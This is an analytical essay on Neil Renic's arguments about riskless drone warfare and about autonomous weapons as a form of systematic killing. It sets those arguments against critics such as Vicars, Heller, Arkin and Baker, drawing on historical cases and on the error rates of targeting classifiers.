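# Neil Renic on autonomous weapons and systematic killing

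## Renic's first question: may a side that runs no risk still kill?

Neil Renic, a scholar of military ethics, studies the right to kill in war and how new weapons affect it. In *Asymmetric Killing* (2020), he asked whether violence can become so one-sided that the stronger party loses its moral basis for using it. His test case was the American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In 2023 he and the political theorist Elke Schwarz extended the inquiry to autonomous weapons, which they compared with earlier forms of systematic killing.

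Renic wrote his doctorate at the University of Queensland between 2015 and 2018 and spent a year of that time at Oxford. He worked at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in Hamburg from 2019 to 2022, then took a research post at the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen. *Neil Renic*, a profile by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), to which he belongs, still places him there, but he is no longer based mainly in Denmark. *Dr Neil Renic*, from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), lists him as a lecturer in ethics at its Canberra campus who keeps a fellowship in Copenhagen. Deane-Peter Baker, who defends autonomous weapons, also works at the Canberra campus and, according to UNSW's *MERLIN*, directs its Military Ethics Research Lab and Innovation Network.

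### Terms

The just war tradition is the body of moral thought on when states may start wars, how soldiers may fight them and how wars should end. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct once the fighting has begun. One of its core principles is distinction, which requires combatants to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and attack only the lawful ones. Nearly a third of the rules in the Red Cross's study of customary IHL involve that principle, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Just war theorists also speak of liability, a moral rather than legal status that is the main subject of Renic's book. A person is liable to attack when attacking him would not wrong him. A strike may be lawful under IHL and still wrong the person it kills.

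An armed drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft flown by a crew on the ground, often from another continent. The crew watches through cameras, and a person decides when to fire. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) can fire without that decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Once someone activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a stored target profile, so the user does not choose the particular victim or the moment. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action and leaves approval to people.

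Writers on these systems classify them by the human's role. With a person "in the loop", the weapon fires only on a human decision. With a person "on the loop", it picks and attacks targets by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With people "out of the loop", nobody supervises the attack. The drones in *Asymmetric Killing* all have someone in the loop, so the book's argument depends on risk rather than on doubts about machine judgement.

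### Structural risk

Killing a stranger is normally murder, but in war soldiers may kill strangers who have done them no personal wrong and who, like them, were sent by a government. In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Sebastian Kaempf argued that soldiers may kill one another because each endangers the other and so acts in self-defence. Renic, later his co-author, went on to refine this argument. If Kaempf is right, a soldier whom nobody can hurt may not kill.

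Put so simply, the answer would rule out attacks that both the just war tradition and IHL allow. A soldier asleep in barracks threatens nobody at that moment, and the driver of a supply lorry may never fire a shot, yet the enemy may bomb them. Renic therefore locates the risk in the force rather than the individual. Paul Vicars, an Air War College fellow who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, explains "structural reciprocal risk" as the danger that each belligerent force imposes collectively, whatever any one of its members does. The soldier and the driver are fair targets because they belong to such a force.

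This version allows considerable asymmetry. A gun crew may shell men who cannot shoot back, provided that those men's army endangers the gunners' comrades elsewhere in the war. The difficulty starts with what Renic calls radical asymmetry, where one side faces almost no physical risk anywhere in the conflict zone. His conclusion about such wars is narrower than the book's title may suggest. He argues that a state fighting only with drones appeals to moral rules that presuppose danger on both sides, and that the rules then lose their coherence, but he does not claim that every drone strike is murder.

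To show that the presupposition is there, Renic goes through what he takes to be the three dominant accounts of killing in war. One is conventionalism, Michael Walzer's view, which treats soldiers on opposing sides as moral equals. They did not start the war, and they may kill each other whatever the merits of their governments' causes. Anyone in uniform is liable to be killed, even before doing anything. On Renic's reading, the uniform stands in for danger. Walzer can declare all soldiers liable in advance because, as a group, they are about to try to kill the other side. Against an enemy that sends only drones, they pose no such threat, so the uniform no longer indicates danger.

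Revisionists, of whom Jeff McMahan is the best known, reject the view that soldiers are liable to be killed simply because they are soldiers. For McMahan, a person becomes liable through his own responsibility for an unjust threat, so an aggressor's soldier is liable and a soldier defending his country against aggression is not. Renic argues that this theory still depends on reciprocity, because revisionists count largely the same people as liable as Walzer does, and can do so only because members of a fighting force are normally responsible for a share of its threat. If a low-level fighter in rural Yemen belongs to a group that cannot reach any Americans, it is hard to identify a threat to Americans for which he is responsible. Renic therefore finds many such targets little different from civilians, according to the summary of his view in The Intercept's *The Psychological Tolls and Moral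 Hazards of Drone Warfare* (2021).

That example depends on the words "to Americans". A fighter who cannot harm a drone crew in Nevada may still be a danger to the next village or to his own government's soldiers, and a revisionist can argue that an outsider may kill him in their defence. The Intercept concedes part of this, calling strikes more justifiable when they support friendly ground forces or hit people who are planning attacks. Renic's case against the revisionists seems strongest for fighters who threaten nobody the attacker is entitled to protect. Philosophical argument cannot settle how many of the dead in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia fit that description.

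Contractarians ground the rules of war in an agreement between states, which want to avoid total war and so accept that soldiers may kill soldiers but must leave civilians alone. Each side's soldiers give up their immunity in exchange for permission to kill. In a drone-only campaign, one side gets the permission and gives up nothing. A contractarian could reply that states agree to rules for wars in general, without knowing which side of which war they will be on, and that a fair agreement may favor one side in some wars. That reply is less convincing when the other side is a poor militia with no prospect of ever holding the advantage.

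Renic's argument has little force against at least one position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes indirect consequentialists, who think the institutions of war are justified if they produce better long-run results than any feasible alternative. A rule that lets armies attack fighters but not civilians might pass that test even in a war where one army is perfectly safe. An indirect consequentialist can therefore accept all of Renic's facts and still deny that anything has become incoherent.

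### Sniping, bombing and drones

People have always complained that new weapons are unfair, and the complaint about drones may fade as the others did. Renic takes this possibility seriously and spends much of the book on two earlier controversies, over snipers and over bombing from crewed aircraft. Snipers often kill people who threaten nobody at that moment, and bomber crews kill people who mostly cannot reach them. Many contemporaries thought both practices dishonourable, but Renic regards both disputes as resolved. The sniper's army was still in the field, where the enemy could strike it, and bomber crews flew into range of guns and fighters.

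Crewed bombing came closest to being free of risk in the American-led wars of the 1990s. Kaempf notes that the 1999 air war over Kosovo was the first war the United States fought without a combat death, and that in most American wars between 1991 and 2003 accidents and friendly fire killed more American personnel than the enemy did. In Afghanistan, the Taliban government fell in November 2001 with 214 CIA operatives and special forces soldiers on the ground. Kaempf concluded that American warfare had already started to move beyond reciprocity. Renic places that shift later, treating the Gulf War and Kosovo as antecedents of radical asymmetry. One reason to place it later is that Yugoslav air defences shot down two American aircraft in 1999, and although rescuers recovered both pilots, the danger to them was real. Risk can also return quickly while troops are present. By August 2012, according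 to Kaempf, the United States had lost 1,961 service members in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq, after losing very few in the invasions.

Still, Americans faced hardly any risk of death in Kosovo and would face none in a drone-only campaign, and one can doubt whether the right to kill should depend on so small a difference. Renic's best answer is that he measures the exposure of a whole force across a whole war. In Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, the United States carried out strikes without a significant ground presence, so its enemies could not fight it elsewhere in the theatre.

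Renic distinguishes the warrior ethos, which is the military profession's idea of what courage and honour require of a soldier, from just war morality, which concerns what a soldier owes to the people he might kill. Soldiers came to accept the sniper and the bomber pilot within their ethos, and Renic thinks they are gradually accepting the drone operator too, so he does not argue that drones are a coward's weapon. Just war morality cannot adapt in the same way, because a change in soldiers' notion of bravery does not make a man in Yemen liable to be killed if he was not liable before.

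The distinction also helps answer the most direct opposing argument. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, whom Vicars cites, holds that leaders are morally obliged to use drones because drones spare soldiers unnecessary risk. This principle is hard to reject, but it concerns how to carry out a killing that is already justified, while Renic is asking whether the killing is justified.

A separate worry is that political leaders may use force more readily when they won't lose soldiers. Michael Boyle, a political scientist at Rutgers University in Camden, writes about this in *The Drone Age*. The Christian Science Monitor's *How drones change the risks that nations are willing to take* compares his view with H.G. Wells's 1907 prediction that machines able to terrorize distant populations at little risk would make wars impossible to end by the established methods. Boyle (2021) reviewed *Asymmetric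 Killing* in the journal *Perspectives on Politics*, Renic reviewed *The Drone Age* in return, and each published a response. A government could address the worry about leaders by using drones rarely and with great restraint, but Renic would still ask whether it may kill people while running no risk itself.

### War or policing

Vicars accepts much of this but denies the conclusion. Renic says that the norms of war not only restrict what soldiers do but also define the structure within which killing counts as an act of war. Vicars thinks this confuses the definition of war, which determines which activities are war, with the rules for conducting it. On his view, if drone-only killing lacks the mutual danger that belongs to war, it falls outside the definition and the rules remain coherent, and the mistake is to apply them to an activity that is not war. Vicars adds that Renic never shows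 how such an activity could destabilize the rules for judging war. He classes the American strikes as international policing, and notes that President Obama and his officials defended them by saying that particular individuals posed a direct and significant threat to Americans.

Vicars seems to be right on the logic. Misapplying a rule does not make it incoherent, and Renic's larger claim about the foundations of just war thinking needs an argument he has not supplied. Vicars is less convincing on the historical record. In 2010 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, defended drone strikes by citing both an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and the Taliban and national self-defence. The administration was combining the language of war with that of individual threat. *Enduring problem of grey drone violence* (2022) calls the "greyness" of such violence contrived.

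Reclassifying the strikes as policing does not help their defenders either. Police may normally kill only to stop a serious and immediate threat to life, and otherwise they have to attempt an arrest. Few attacks on low-level fighters would pass that test. Renic describes the change as one "from an adversarial contestation to something more closely approximating judicial sanction". This is close to the view of Vicars, who calls scepticism about warlike justifications for these strikes reasonable and even necessary. Although they disagree about whether just war theory is in trouble, they largely agree that its permissions to kill do not automatically extend to drone-only campaigns.

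The choice of category also matters to the people targeted by drones. Weiner (2017), in *Just War Theory & the Conduct of Asymmetric Warfare*, says it is profoundly unsettled whether fighters for non-state groups have the same rights as soldiers, including protection on capture. He would grant them those rights in some conflicts that have reached the level of war. A government is inconsistent if it treats such men as combatants when it fires on them and as criminals when they fire back.

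### What Renic fears will follow

Renic predicts two consequences of radical asymmetry. Both concern how people behave, so they are easier to test than the argument about coherence. He expects the stronger side to dehumanize the weaker. When the enemy cannot fight back, killing him is no longer a contest but the removal of something unwanted, and Renic compares strikes outside active combat to "disinfection". A 2018 article of his is titled "A Gardener's Vision", an image the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman had used for modern mass murder, in which planners treat people as weeds. Renic's later work with Schwarz on systematic killing returns to this idea.

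Vicars finds Renic's evidence of dehumanization thin, since it consists of American policy, remarks by policymakers and the experience of one airman. He points out that soldiers have dehumanized their enemies in every kind of war, that some people are more prone to it than others, and that a little of it may be necessary for anyone who has to kill. Renic would need to show that drone crews dehumanize their enemies more than other soldiers do, to the point of killing without justification.

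The best material on this comes from Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine lieutenant colonel who drew on hundreds of interviews with drone operators for *On Killing Remotely*. Much of it supports Vicars. One analyst spent six months watching a man he came to regard as a good father, and found the strike emotionally hard. Another operator said it was ridiculous to think that crews do not see their targets' humanity. But the same operator wished that his target had been an unknown man in a car, because "those shots are easy". To make the work more bearable, Phelps suggests using technical language for the people under surveillance and ensuring that whoever studies a man's family life is not the one who fires. Armed forces that followed this advice would deliberately produce the detachment that Renic fears. The interviews are therefore evidence against the view that distance by itself numbs people,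 but they suggest that anonymity and procedure might.

The Intercept reports a darker case from Helmand Province in Afghanistan, where in 2019 commanders fixated on kill counts authorized strikes on unarmed people who wore tactical vests or were suspected of carrying walkie-talkies. Participants called the campaign "nihilistic". The case does not fit Renic's theory neatly or isolate the effect of running no risk, because American troops were then fighting and dying in Afghanistan. The same is true of the August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians after a crew mistook his water containers for parts of a bomb. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed thirteen American service members at the city's airport, and fear for the remaining troops contributed to the error.

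Renic also predicts that violence will move to civilians, because a group that cannot reach its enemy's soldiers will attack whomever it can reach. Trent Gibson, a Marine major, made a related point in a 2009 paper about Iraq and Afghanistan. He thought that heavy armour and force protection had moved the "burden of risk" from the troops to the local population. Vicars replies that the United States may send drones after these groups because they already attack civilians. He sees no reason to think that they would stop if it put soldiers within their range. Al-Qaeda did attack civilians first, killing almost three thousand people in 2001, before the drone campaigns began.

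It does not fully refute the prediction, because a group that already kills civilians may kill more of them, or choose different ones, when it has no soldiers to attack. Testing this would require comparing militant attacks before and after drones arrived, and Renic argues here more from logic than from evidence, as Vicars observes. Renic and Kaempf (2023) later make a case that is easier to defend in *Violence re-directed*, where they argue for widening "due care", the care that soldiers owe to civilians, to include foreseeable harm of this kind. On that view, a commander who could foresee that his choice of weapons would make enemy attacks on civilians more likely has to count those deaths when he chooses, even if he is not the original cause of the attacks.

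## How systematic killing degrades the target and the killer

Autonomous weapons remove the human decision to fire that drones still require, and some defenders of these weapons expect them to commit fewer atrocities than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that engineers can build machines without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement, so they will not kill out of anger or frustration. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) accept that rage and fear have always led soldiers to murder innocent people, but they object that many atrocities are dispassionate. Officials and soldiers who felt no particular anger organized some of the worst killing in modern history, and a weapon without emotions offers no protection against killing of that kind.

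They begin with the philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1959 wrote to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who felt immense guilt over his small part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders warned that people could now contribute, "like screws in a machine", to acts whose effects they could not picture and would never have approved. Eatherly is a slightly awkward example because he did come to feel guilty, though only afterwards, when his guilt could no longer affect the mission.

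Renic and Schwarz call the danger "intensified systematization", meaning violence in which calculation, classification and optimization for elimination become paramount. They do not condemn all systematization in war. Armies have always been organized, and the laws of war are themselves a system of fixed rules that apply regardless of what a soldier feels. Renic and Schwarz describe a spectrum from the routine and unproblematic to the genocidal, but they hold that intensified systematization is intrinsic to AI-enabled LAWS. This argument no longer depends on radical asymmetry, because two evenly matched armies could both kill in this way.

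### Four histories

Renic and Schwarz use "target degradation" to mean the loss of moral status that people suffer when others sort them into categories for killing. A fixed category hides the differences between its members, including those that determine whether a particular person is liable to attack.

Renic and Schwarz's earliest detailed case is the Boer War. In 1901 Lord Kitchener, the British commander in South Africa, tried to defeat Boer guerrillas by clearing the country that fed them. The historian Thomas Pakenham likens the operation to a sporting shoot, with success measured by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. Renic and Schwarz wrongly attribute this passage to Kitchener himself. British troops burned farms and forced families into camps, where about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died. Renic and Schwarz use the case to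 show a whole population becoming a target, with no opportunity for anyone in it to prove their innocence. The case only partly fits, because most of the dead in the camps died of diseases such as measles and typhoid, which better administration could have prevented. Neglect killed more of them than any plan to kill did, although treating the whole population as a target had made their survival a low priority.

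The Nazi camps are the extreme case. Each prisoner wore a coloured triangle that marked him or her as a Jew, a political prisoner, a homosexual, a Jehovah's Witness or a member of some other class. Hannah Arendt wrote that under the SS, bestiality gave way to "an absolutely cold and systematic destruction of human bodies". Renic and Schwarz want readers to see the process at its most pathological so that they can recognize milder forms elsewhere. They expect some readers to doubt the example's relevance, and there is reason to doubt it. The Nazi leadership had already decided on ideological grounds whom to destroy. Classification made that decision easier to carry out, but this doesn't show that classification leads people to kill.

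Vietnam fits the argument more closely. Robert McNamara, who came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company, believed that with enough data the United States could manage a war rationally, and the military measured its progress by the number of enemy dead. Soldiers under pressure to raise that number had a reason to overcount. Anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes became a potential enemy, and an American medic, Wayne Smith, remembered the body count as "a real incentivizing of death". In *The My Lai Massacre*, the social psychologists Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton (1989) describe where this could lead. In March 1968 a company of American infantry killed hundreds of unarmed villagers, and the official tally recorded 128 Viet Cong dead and three captured weapons. The way the army measured success helped to widen the category of people whom soldiers felt free to shoot, even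 though nobody had set out to exterminate a people.

Renic and Schwarz find a similar drift in the American drone programme. Officials first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed terrorists of the highest rank. The standard slipped as strikes became routine, until the United States was killing, in the journalist Ryan Devereaux's phrase, "a never-ending stream of nobodies". Barack Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice". According to one intelligence source, analysts stopped using a hunted man's name and saw him as just a "selector", which dehumanized him before anyone had asked whether killing him was legitimate. These analysts probably knew far more about their targets than Kitchener's troops knew about any Boer, but the better data did not make them treat those targets as individuals.

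### From a person to a probability

LAWS would do this sorting by computer. For example, a weapon might identify people from camera images, which its software receives as grids of pixels, each represented by numbers for brightness and colour. Before deployment, engineers train a neural network on many pictures that people have labelled, for example as "enemy" or "not enemy". The network adjusts itself until it responds to features, such as edges and shapes, that help distinguish the labels. When the camera picks up a new person, the network computes how strongly those features are present and converts the result into a confidence score, say 92 per cent. If the score exceeds a threshold that somebody has set, the weapon attacks.

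That percentage measures how closely a person resembles the pictures labelled "enemy", not whether he is liable to attack. Liability depends on what he has done or is about to do, and a farmer with a rifle may resemble the pictures very closely. Even a small error rate can do great harm when fighters are few. If a crowd of 1,000 people contains ten fighters, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians, it will flag nine or ten fighters and about fifty civilians. A higher threshold would spare some of the civilians but miss more of the fighters, so whoever sets it is deciding how many innocent people the weapon may kill.

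Renic and Schwarz expect such systems to combine images with data on behaviour, context and perhaps health, and to infer who departs from a normal pattern. People often find patterns where none exist, and software can build that tendency into every decision. The person targeted cannot know which of his data counted against him. Nothing unique to him can help him either, because the system registers only what he shares with others.

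Renic and Schwarz locate the offence to human dignity in the process that leads to a strike. They think it would be a mistake to locate it in the wound, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may carry the same missile and cause the same injuries. They argue that people deserve to be free of attack by systems that cannot assess and weigh their moral worth. The legal scholar Christof Heyns had made the related point that a person facing a machine has not even a slim chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

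Like autonomous weapons, artillery shells cannot weigh anyone's worth, yet most people accept artillery. In *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the supposed difference in respect between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* makes the broader point that critics have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity.

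Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to a version of this objection in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Soldiers sometimes practise "reconnaissance by fire", shooting into an area without knowing whom they will hit. Schwarz and Renic say that such a soldier still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one. The reply seems incomplete, because a commander who activates an autonomous weapon understands this too. A better reply might start from the fact that a classifier, unlike a shell, singles out a particular person as an enemy, on grounds that he cannot contest and that no human need have considered.

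### Kelman's three conditions

Agent degradation is the loss of moral agency in people who work within a system of killing. Renic and Schwarz base their account of it on a 1973 article by Kelman. Kelman thought hatred explains less about massacres than people assume. He identified three conditions that weaken people's normal inhibitions against killing: authorization, routinization and dehumanization.

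Authorization means that someone in legitimate authority orders, encourages or tolerates the violence, so a subordinate no longer feels that the moral choice is his. Routinization breaks the work into small steps, so the worker concentrates on doing each one properly and never has to ask what the work is for. Dehumanization puts the victims outside the community of people to whom he owes anything. Kelman (2005), in *The policy context of torture*, later found the same conditions among torturers, whose training and professional vocabulary let them regard cruelty as the routine application of a skill. Lieutenant William Calley, the only man convicted over My Lai, offered something close to all three in his defence. He said he was carrying out orders, that destroying the enemy was his job that day, and that the men, women and children "were all classified the same".

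Renic and Schwarz argue that with LAWS, the machine's authority takes the place of a superior's order. Few operators or commanders fully understand how the software reaches its results, and they tend to trust it because it appears neutral and more capable than they are. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is reason to doubt it. Time pressure makes the bias worse, since someone supervising a weapon may have only seconds to stop it. Renic and Schwarz also cite research on air defence systems suggesting that operators may know too little about the situation, or about how the system ranks threats, to make a meaningful choice.

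The comparison with Kelman is rather loose. Calley testified that a soldier who refused an order in the face of the enemy could be put to death, and an operator who disagrees with a computer does not normally face that risk. Automation bias is also mainly a misjudgment of the machine's reliability, whereas Kelman's subordinates gave up responsibility for a decision whether or not they thought it correct. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2025) argues that deference is a problem only when the machine is wrong, and that people also go wrong by ignoring good advice. He is right about individual errors, but a system may correctly apply a category that nobody should have used, and an operator used to deferring is less likely to object.

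Routinization applies more directly to autonomous weapons. One team designs the system, another programs it, a commander sets the parameters and an operator watches a screen, and each can do the job well without thinking about the killing as a whole. Schwarz and Renic give the example of Project Maven, an American programme whose software proposes targets for people to approve. A user could approve as many as 80 in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. At that pace, human approval may not be much of a safeguard. It also leaves no time for hesitation, which Renic and Schwarz value. Soldiers are often unsure who somebody is or whether they may attack him, and this doubt gives them an opportunity to hold their fire.

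Renic and Schwarz argue that dehumanization affects the operator as well as the target. Kelman wrote that a perpetrator who obeys without question and works by routine stops acting on his own values, and Renic and Schwarz expect the same of people who handle human beings only as data. If nobody supervises the weapon, however, there is no operator to be affected, so the argument has to be about commanders, programmers and officials. Renic and Schwarz offer less evidence about them.

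### What autonomy adds

Renic and Schwarz deny that the violence of LAWS is morally close to the mass killings of the twentieth century. They claim only an "echo", a set of conditions that "might facilitate moral infraction". But people carried out every step in the historical cases, so these cases cannot show directly what happens when a machine takes over the final step. The selection is also one-sided, because armies use procedure to protect civilians too, for instance through lists of sites they may not strike and legal review of targets. A fair test of whether systematic procedure weakens restraint would have to include these.

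During the My Lai massacre, several American soldiers refused or avoided Lieutenant Calley's orders to kill villagers. Private James Dursi would not fire even though a comrade, Paul Meadlo, was weeping and yelling at him to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed to help the villagers and told his crew to open fire on the American soldiers if they shot at the villagers. He then stood between the two groups until other helicopters had taken the villagers away. If someone gives an autonomous weapon an unlawful target profile, there is no soldier at the point of firing who might refuse.

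The same morning also supports Arkin. The company had held a funeral the day before for a sergeant killed by a booby trap, many of the men wanted revenge, and some of them committed rape, which no machine would have done. Kelman and Hamilton think the soldiers' anger was more a result of the violence than its source, which supports Renic and Schwarz. But the refusals saved only a few villagers. The orders were also so vague that army investigators could not establish what Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who planned the operation, had wanted done with civilians. An autonomous weapon needs a definite target profile, and it might be easier to hold somebody responsible for writing one than for giving vague orders.

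LAWS can also cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from minutes to seconds, according to Renic and Schwarz. In 2021 the American general John Murray asked an audience at a military academy whether a human could make a hundred separate decisions about a swarm of attacking robots, and whether a human needed to be in the loop at all. The killing at My Lai lasted hours, long enough for Thompson to notice it, report it and land. If an army's weapons all ran the same faulty software, they might repeat one mistake in many places before anyone noticed.

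The drone programme complicates the argument about those who kill. Renic and Schwarz concede in a note that dehumanization there worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy and psychological strain, as do Wayne Phelps's interviews. Working inside a system of killing evidently does not always destroy moral feeling, even in the people closest to the act. Yet this may strengthen the case against autonomy, because a government that replaced its crews with LAWS would keep the dehumanization at the level of policy and remove the people who still felt something. Massimiliano Cappuccio and his colleagues, who defend autonomous weapons, count removing the crews as a benefit because it spares soldiers the moral injury that killing can cause. The strength of the case against autonomy depends largely on whether the strain ever prevents a wrongful strike.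 It may have prevented some, but it did not stop the drift towards killing "nobodies".

### Uniforms at sea and "military-age males"

Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* reports that Renic, speaking at a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, said some uses would be less problematic than others. His example was a weapon at sea, away from civilians, that had to recognize a uniformed enemy on the deck of a ship. He feared autonomous weapons hard-coded with a category such as "military-age male", which he said had already produced a great deal of misery and unjust harm.

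The second example is a better answer to Heller than automation bias. A weapon could identify men of military age with perfect accuracy and still repeatedly kill civilians, and better sensors would only make it kill them more efficiently. A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that IHL already forbids such a profile, since being of military age does not make a man a combatant, and that the fault lies with whoever wrote the profile.

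The naval example is harder to reconcile with *Crimes of Dispassion*. Software would also reduce the sailor on deck to features, a probability and a threshold, and the weapon could not weigh his moral worth any more than it could a farmer's. If dignity rules out killing by such a process, it does so at sea too. Renic may think that the offence remains but the danger to everyone else is smaller. In that case, the less troubling uses differ from the worst mainly in how well the category matches the people who are liable to attack, and governments could address that by restricting where armies may use these weapons and against which targets.

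## The case that machines would fight more lawfully, and the reply

Defenders of autonomous weapons only have to show that machines can obey the law better than soldiers, who often break or misapply it. Arkin built his case on this comparison. As Schieman summarizes it in an essay on Arkin's work, people set an imperfect standard that engineers might one day match or greatly exceed. Arkin proposed leaving out anger and fear and storing the laws of war in a part of the machine's memory that persists from mission to mission. Changing those rules would take a special "two-key" permission, so one enraged commander could not simply order the weapon to shoot prisoners.

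In his 2022 book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Baker argues that an operator can't delegate a decision to a weapon, because a weapon decides nothing and carries out what people intend. When an artillery battery returns enemy fire, it also hits men and vehicles its commander doesn't know about. Baker thinks a well-designed autonomous weapon could let the commander specify more exactly what to hit.

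Heller (2023), who holds a chair at the Copenhagen centre where Renic is a fellow, draws on both men and makes the fullest case in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He says critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research suggest that real people do none of this reliably in danger. They fall back on intuition and stereotypes, they tire, and fear and anger distort what they notice. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will in time comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have. He adds that IHL requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians, so a state that could save civilians by using such a weapon would have to use it, even though a ban would forbid it.

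The best evidence for this view of soldiers comes from Larry Lewis, who studied American operations for the research organization CNA. In its 2018 report *Redefining Human Control*, he found that about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper shot at a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. In a 2022 article, Heller and Lena Trabucco overstated the finding as nearly half of all civilian casualties in the country, which would include the Taliban's victims. Lewis's narrower figure still supports this view of soldiers. The people in these cases were not acting out of hatred, and a better view of the target might have stopped them.

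Lewis thought human judgement essential, but wanted armies to apply it throughout the targeting process instead of relying on whoever pulls the trigger. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan planned operations with more attention to civilians, partly by studying normal life in an area. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. This counts against Heller's belief that people are almost impossible to correct, and is also an example of systematic procedure protecting civilians.

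Heller would move the decisions earlier still. Many critics want "meaningful human control", which ICRAC defines as requiring a supervisor to understand the target area fully, have time to deliberate and be able to stop the attack quickly. Heller doubts that anyone could meet these conditions in a fast battle. Supervisors trust machines too much or too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing. Heller instead adopts "meaningful human certification", an idea that M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former navy pilot, set out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Before the fighting, while they are rested, unafraid and have time to argue, people choose a lawful kind of target and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well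 as soldiers could.

Certification would probably reduce mistakes of the kind Lewis describes, but it would also have calm officials sorting people into categories far from the killing, which is what Renic and Schwarz fear most. Arkin's locked rules have the same problem. Heller points out that soldiers seem to carry out unlawful orders more often than they refuse them, whereas a machine with such rules would never attack anyone it had classed as a civilian. But it would still attack everyone its programmers had wrongly programmed it to class as a combatant.

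### Programming a weapon and deciding to kill

Heller argues that whoever wrote an autonomous weapon's targeting rule, including its confidence threshold, and switched the weapon on has decided to kill. Older weapons work in a similar way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can hunt for any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War lay in deep water and fired at submarines that sounded like Soviet ones. Few people thought either weapon had taken a moral decision away from anyone.

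Schwarz and Renic agree that machines do not decide as people do. They object that the machine takes over a role in war that people used to have, and that the person who programs it cannot know whom it will kill. They also reject the comparison with torpedoes and mines, because the systems that worry them will use AI to pick targets by much broader criteria and with far less supervision.

Heller is more convincing on responsibility. A person who sets a trap is answerable for whoever walks into it, and Schwarz and Renic do not show that an autonomous weapon is different. Their argument about judgement is stronger, because deciding on a rule is different from judging a case. Between activation and firing, a ceasefire may begin, a unit may surrender or a school may open, and a soldier can take such changes into account. This matters more when a weapon searches a town for two days than when a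 torpedo runs for a few minutes through empty sea, because more is likely to change. The disagreement is therefore partly one of degree, and limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search would narrow it.

### What the law asks of a soldier

Schwarz and Renic argue that lawmakers designed IHL around human capacities and failings, and that critics are right to doubt whether machines can fit into it. Heller replies that most of its rules depend on what a soldier can see. A man in enemy uniform is a lawful target, even if he wishes to surrender, until he shows it by raising his hands or waving a white flag. Heller calls this the law's own "machine logic" and says that soldiers can obey IHL because its rules are so simple. He complains that his critics assert the need for human judgement without explaining it. The complaint seems fair, since they do not name a rule in their essay that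 a machine could never follow.

Heller's own article comes closer to naming one. He discusses a case from Human Rights Watch in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them. If the guns are recognizably toys, he thinks a machine could learn to tell. If they look real, and the mother shouts nothing to reveal that they are toys, he grants that a person would better understand the situation. He also accepts that machines will struggle, in some settings, with proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. That advantage depends on the state of the whole battle. IHL also protects soldiers too badly wounded to fight, and an unconscious soldier cannot signal that he is out of the fight.

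How much these concessions matter depends on the war. They cover a fairly small part of the fighting between two uniformed armies, where Heller's claim that a target's intentions are usually irrelevant is plausible. But an attacker facing fighters who dress like civilians has to work out what people are doing and why. Renic's argument began with the campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which were mostly against such fighters.

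### The accuracy figures

Heller reports that a Chinese company, Malong Technologies, built software that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, roughly the human level. He also cites PatScan, a security product that recognizes certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Schwarz and Renic object that both figures come from the makers, and that PatScan's comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Heller conceded the point about corporate claims and wrote that states must not let companies determine whether a weapon is lawful.

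Even if the 95 per cent figure were true, it would not settle much. *Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) points out that detecting a firearm, even together with data on clothes, gestures and location, is not enough to make its holder a valid target. A system that accurate would also flag mostly non-fighters if fighters were as rare as in the crowd of 1,000, where they were one person in a hundred. In an illustrative crowd of 10,000 with the same proportion, a system that correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of everyone else would flag 590 people, of whom 95, or about 16 per cent, would be fighters.

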